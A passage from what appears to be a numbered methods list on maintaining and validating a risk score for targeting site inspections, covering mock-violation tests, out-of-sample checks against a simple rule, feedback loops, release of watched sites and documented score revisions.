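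6. **Test detection.** Repeat the exercises with mock violations, and recalculate the estimates if inspectors find fewer than expected.
7. **Test the score on later data.** Fit it to earlier years, apply it to the most recent ones, and compare it with a simple rule such as the number of serious discrepancies per visit. If the simple rule does as well, use it.
8. **Look for feedback loops.** Compare findings per visit between countries and types of site, first for all visits and then for floor visits alone.
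9. **Update the watched group.** Release sites after three clean visits in a row, and schedule visits to any watched site that has not had one for two years.
10. **Change the score only for a stated reason.** Record the old and new versions, and recalculate the past year's inspection probabilities with the new one to see which countries would have received more visits.
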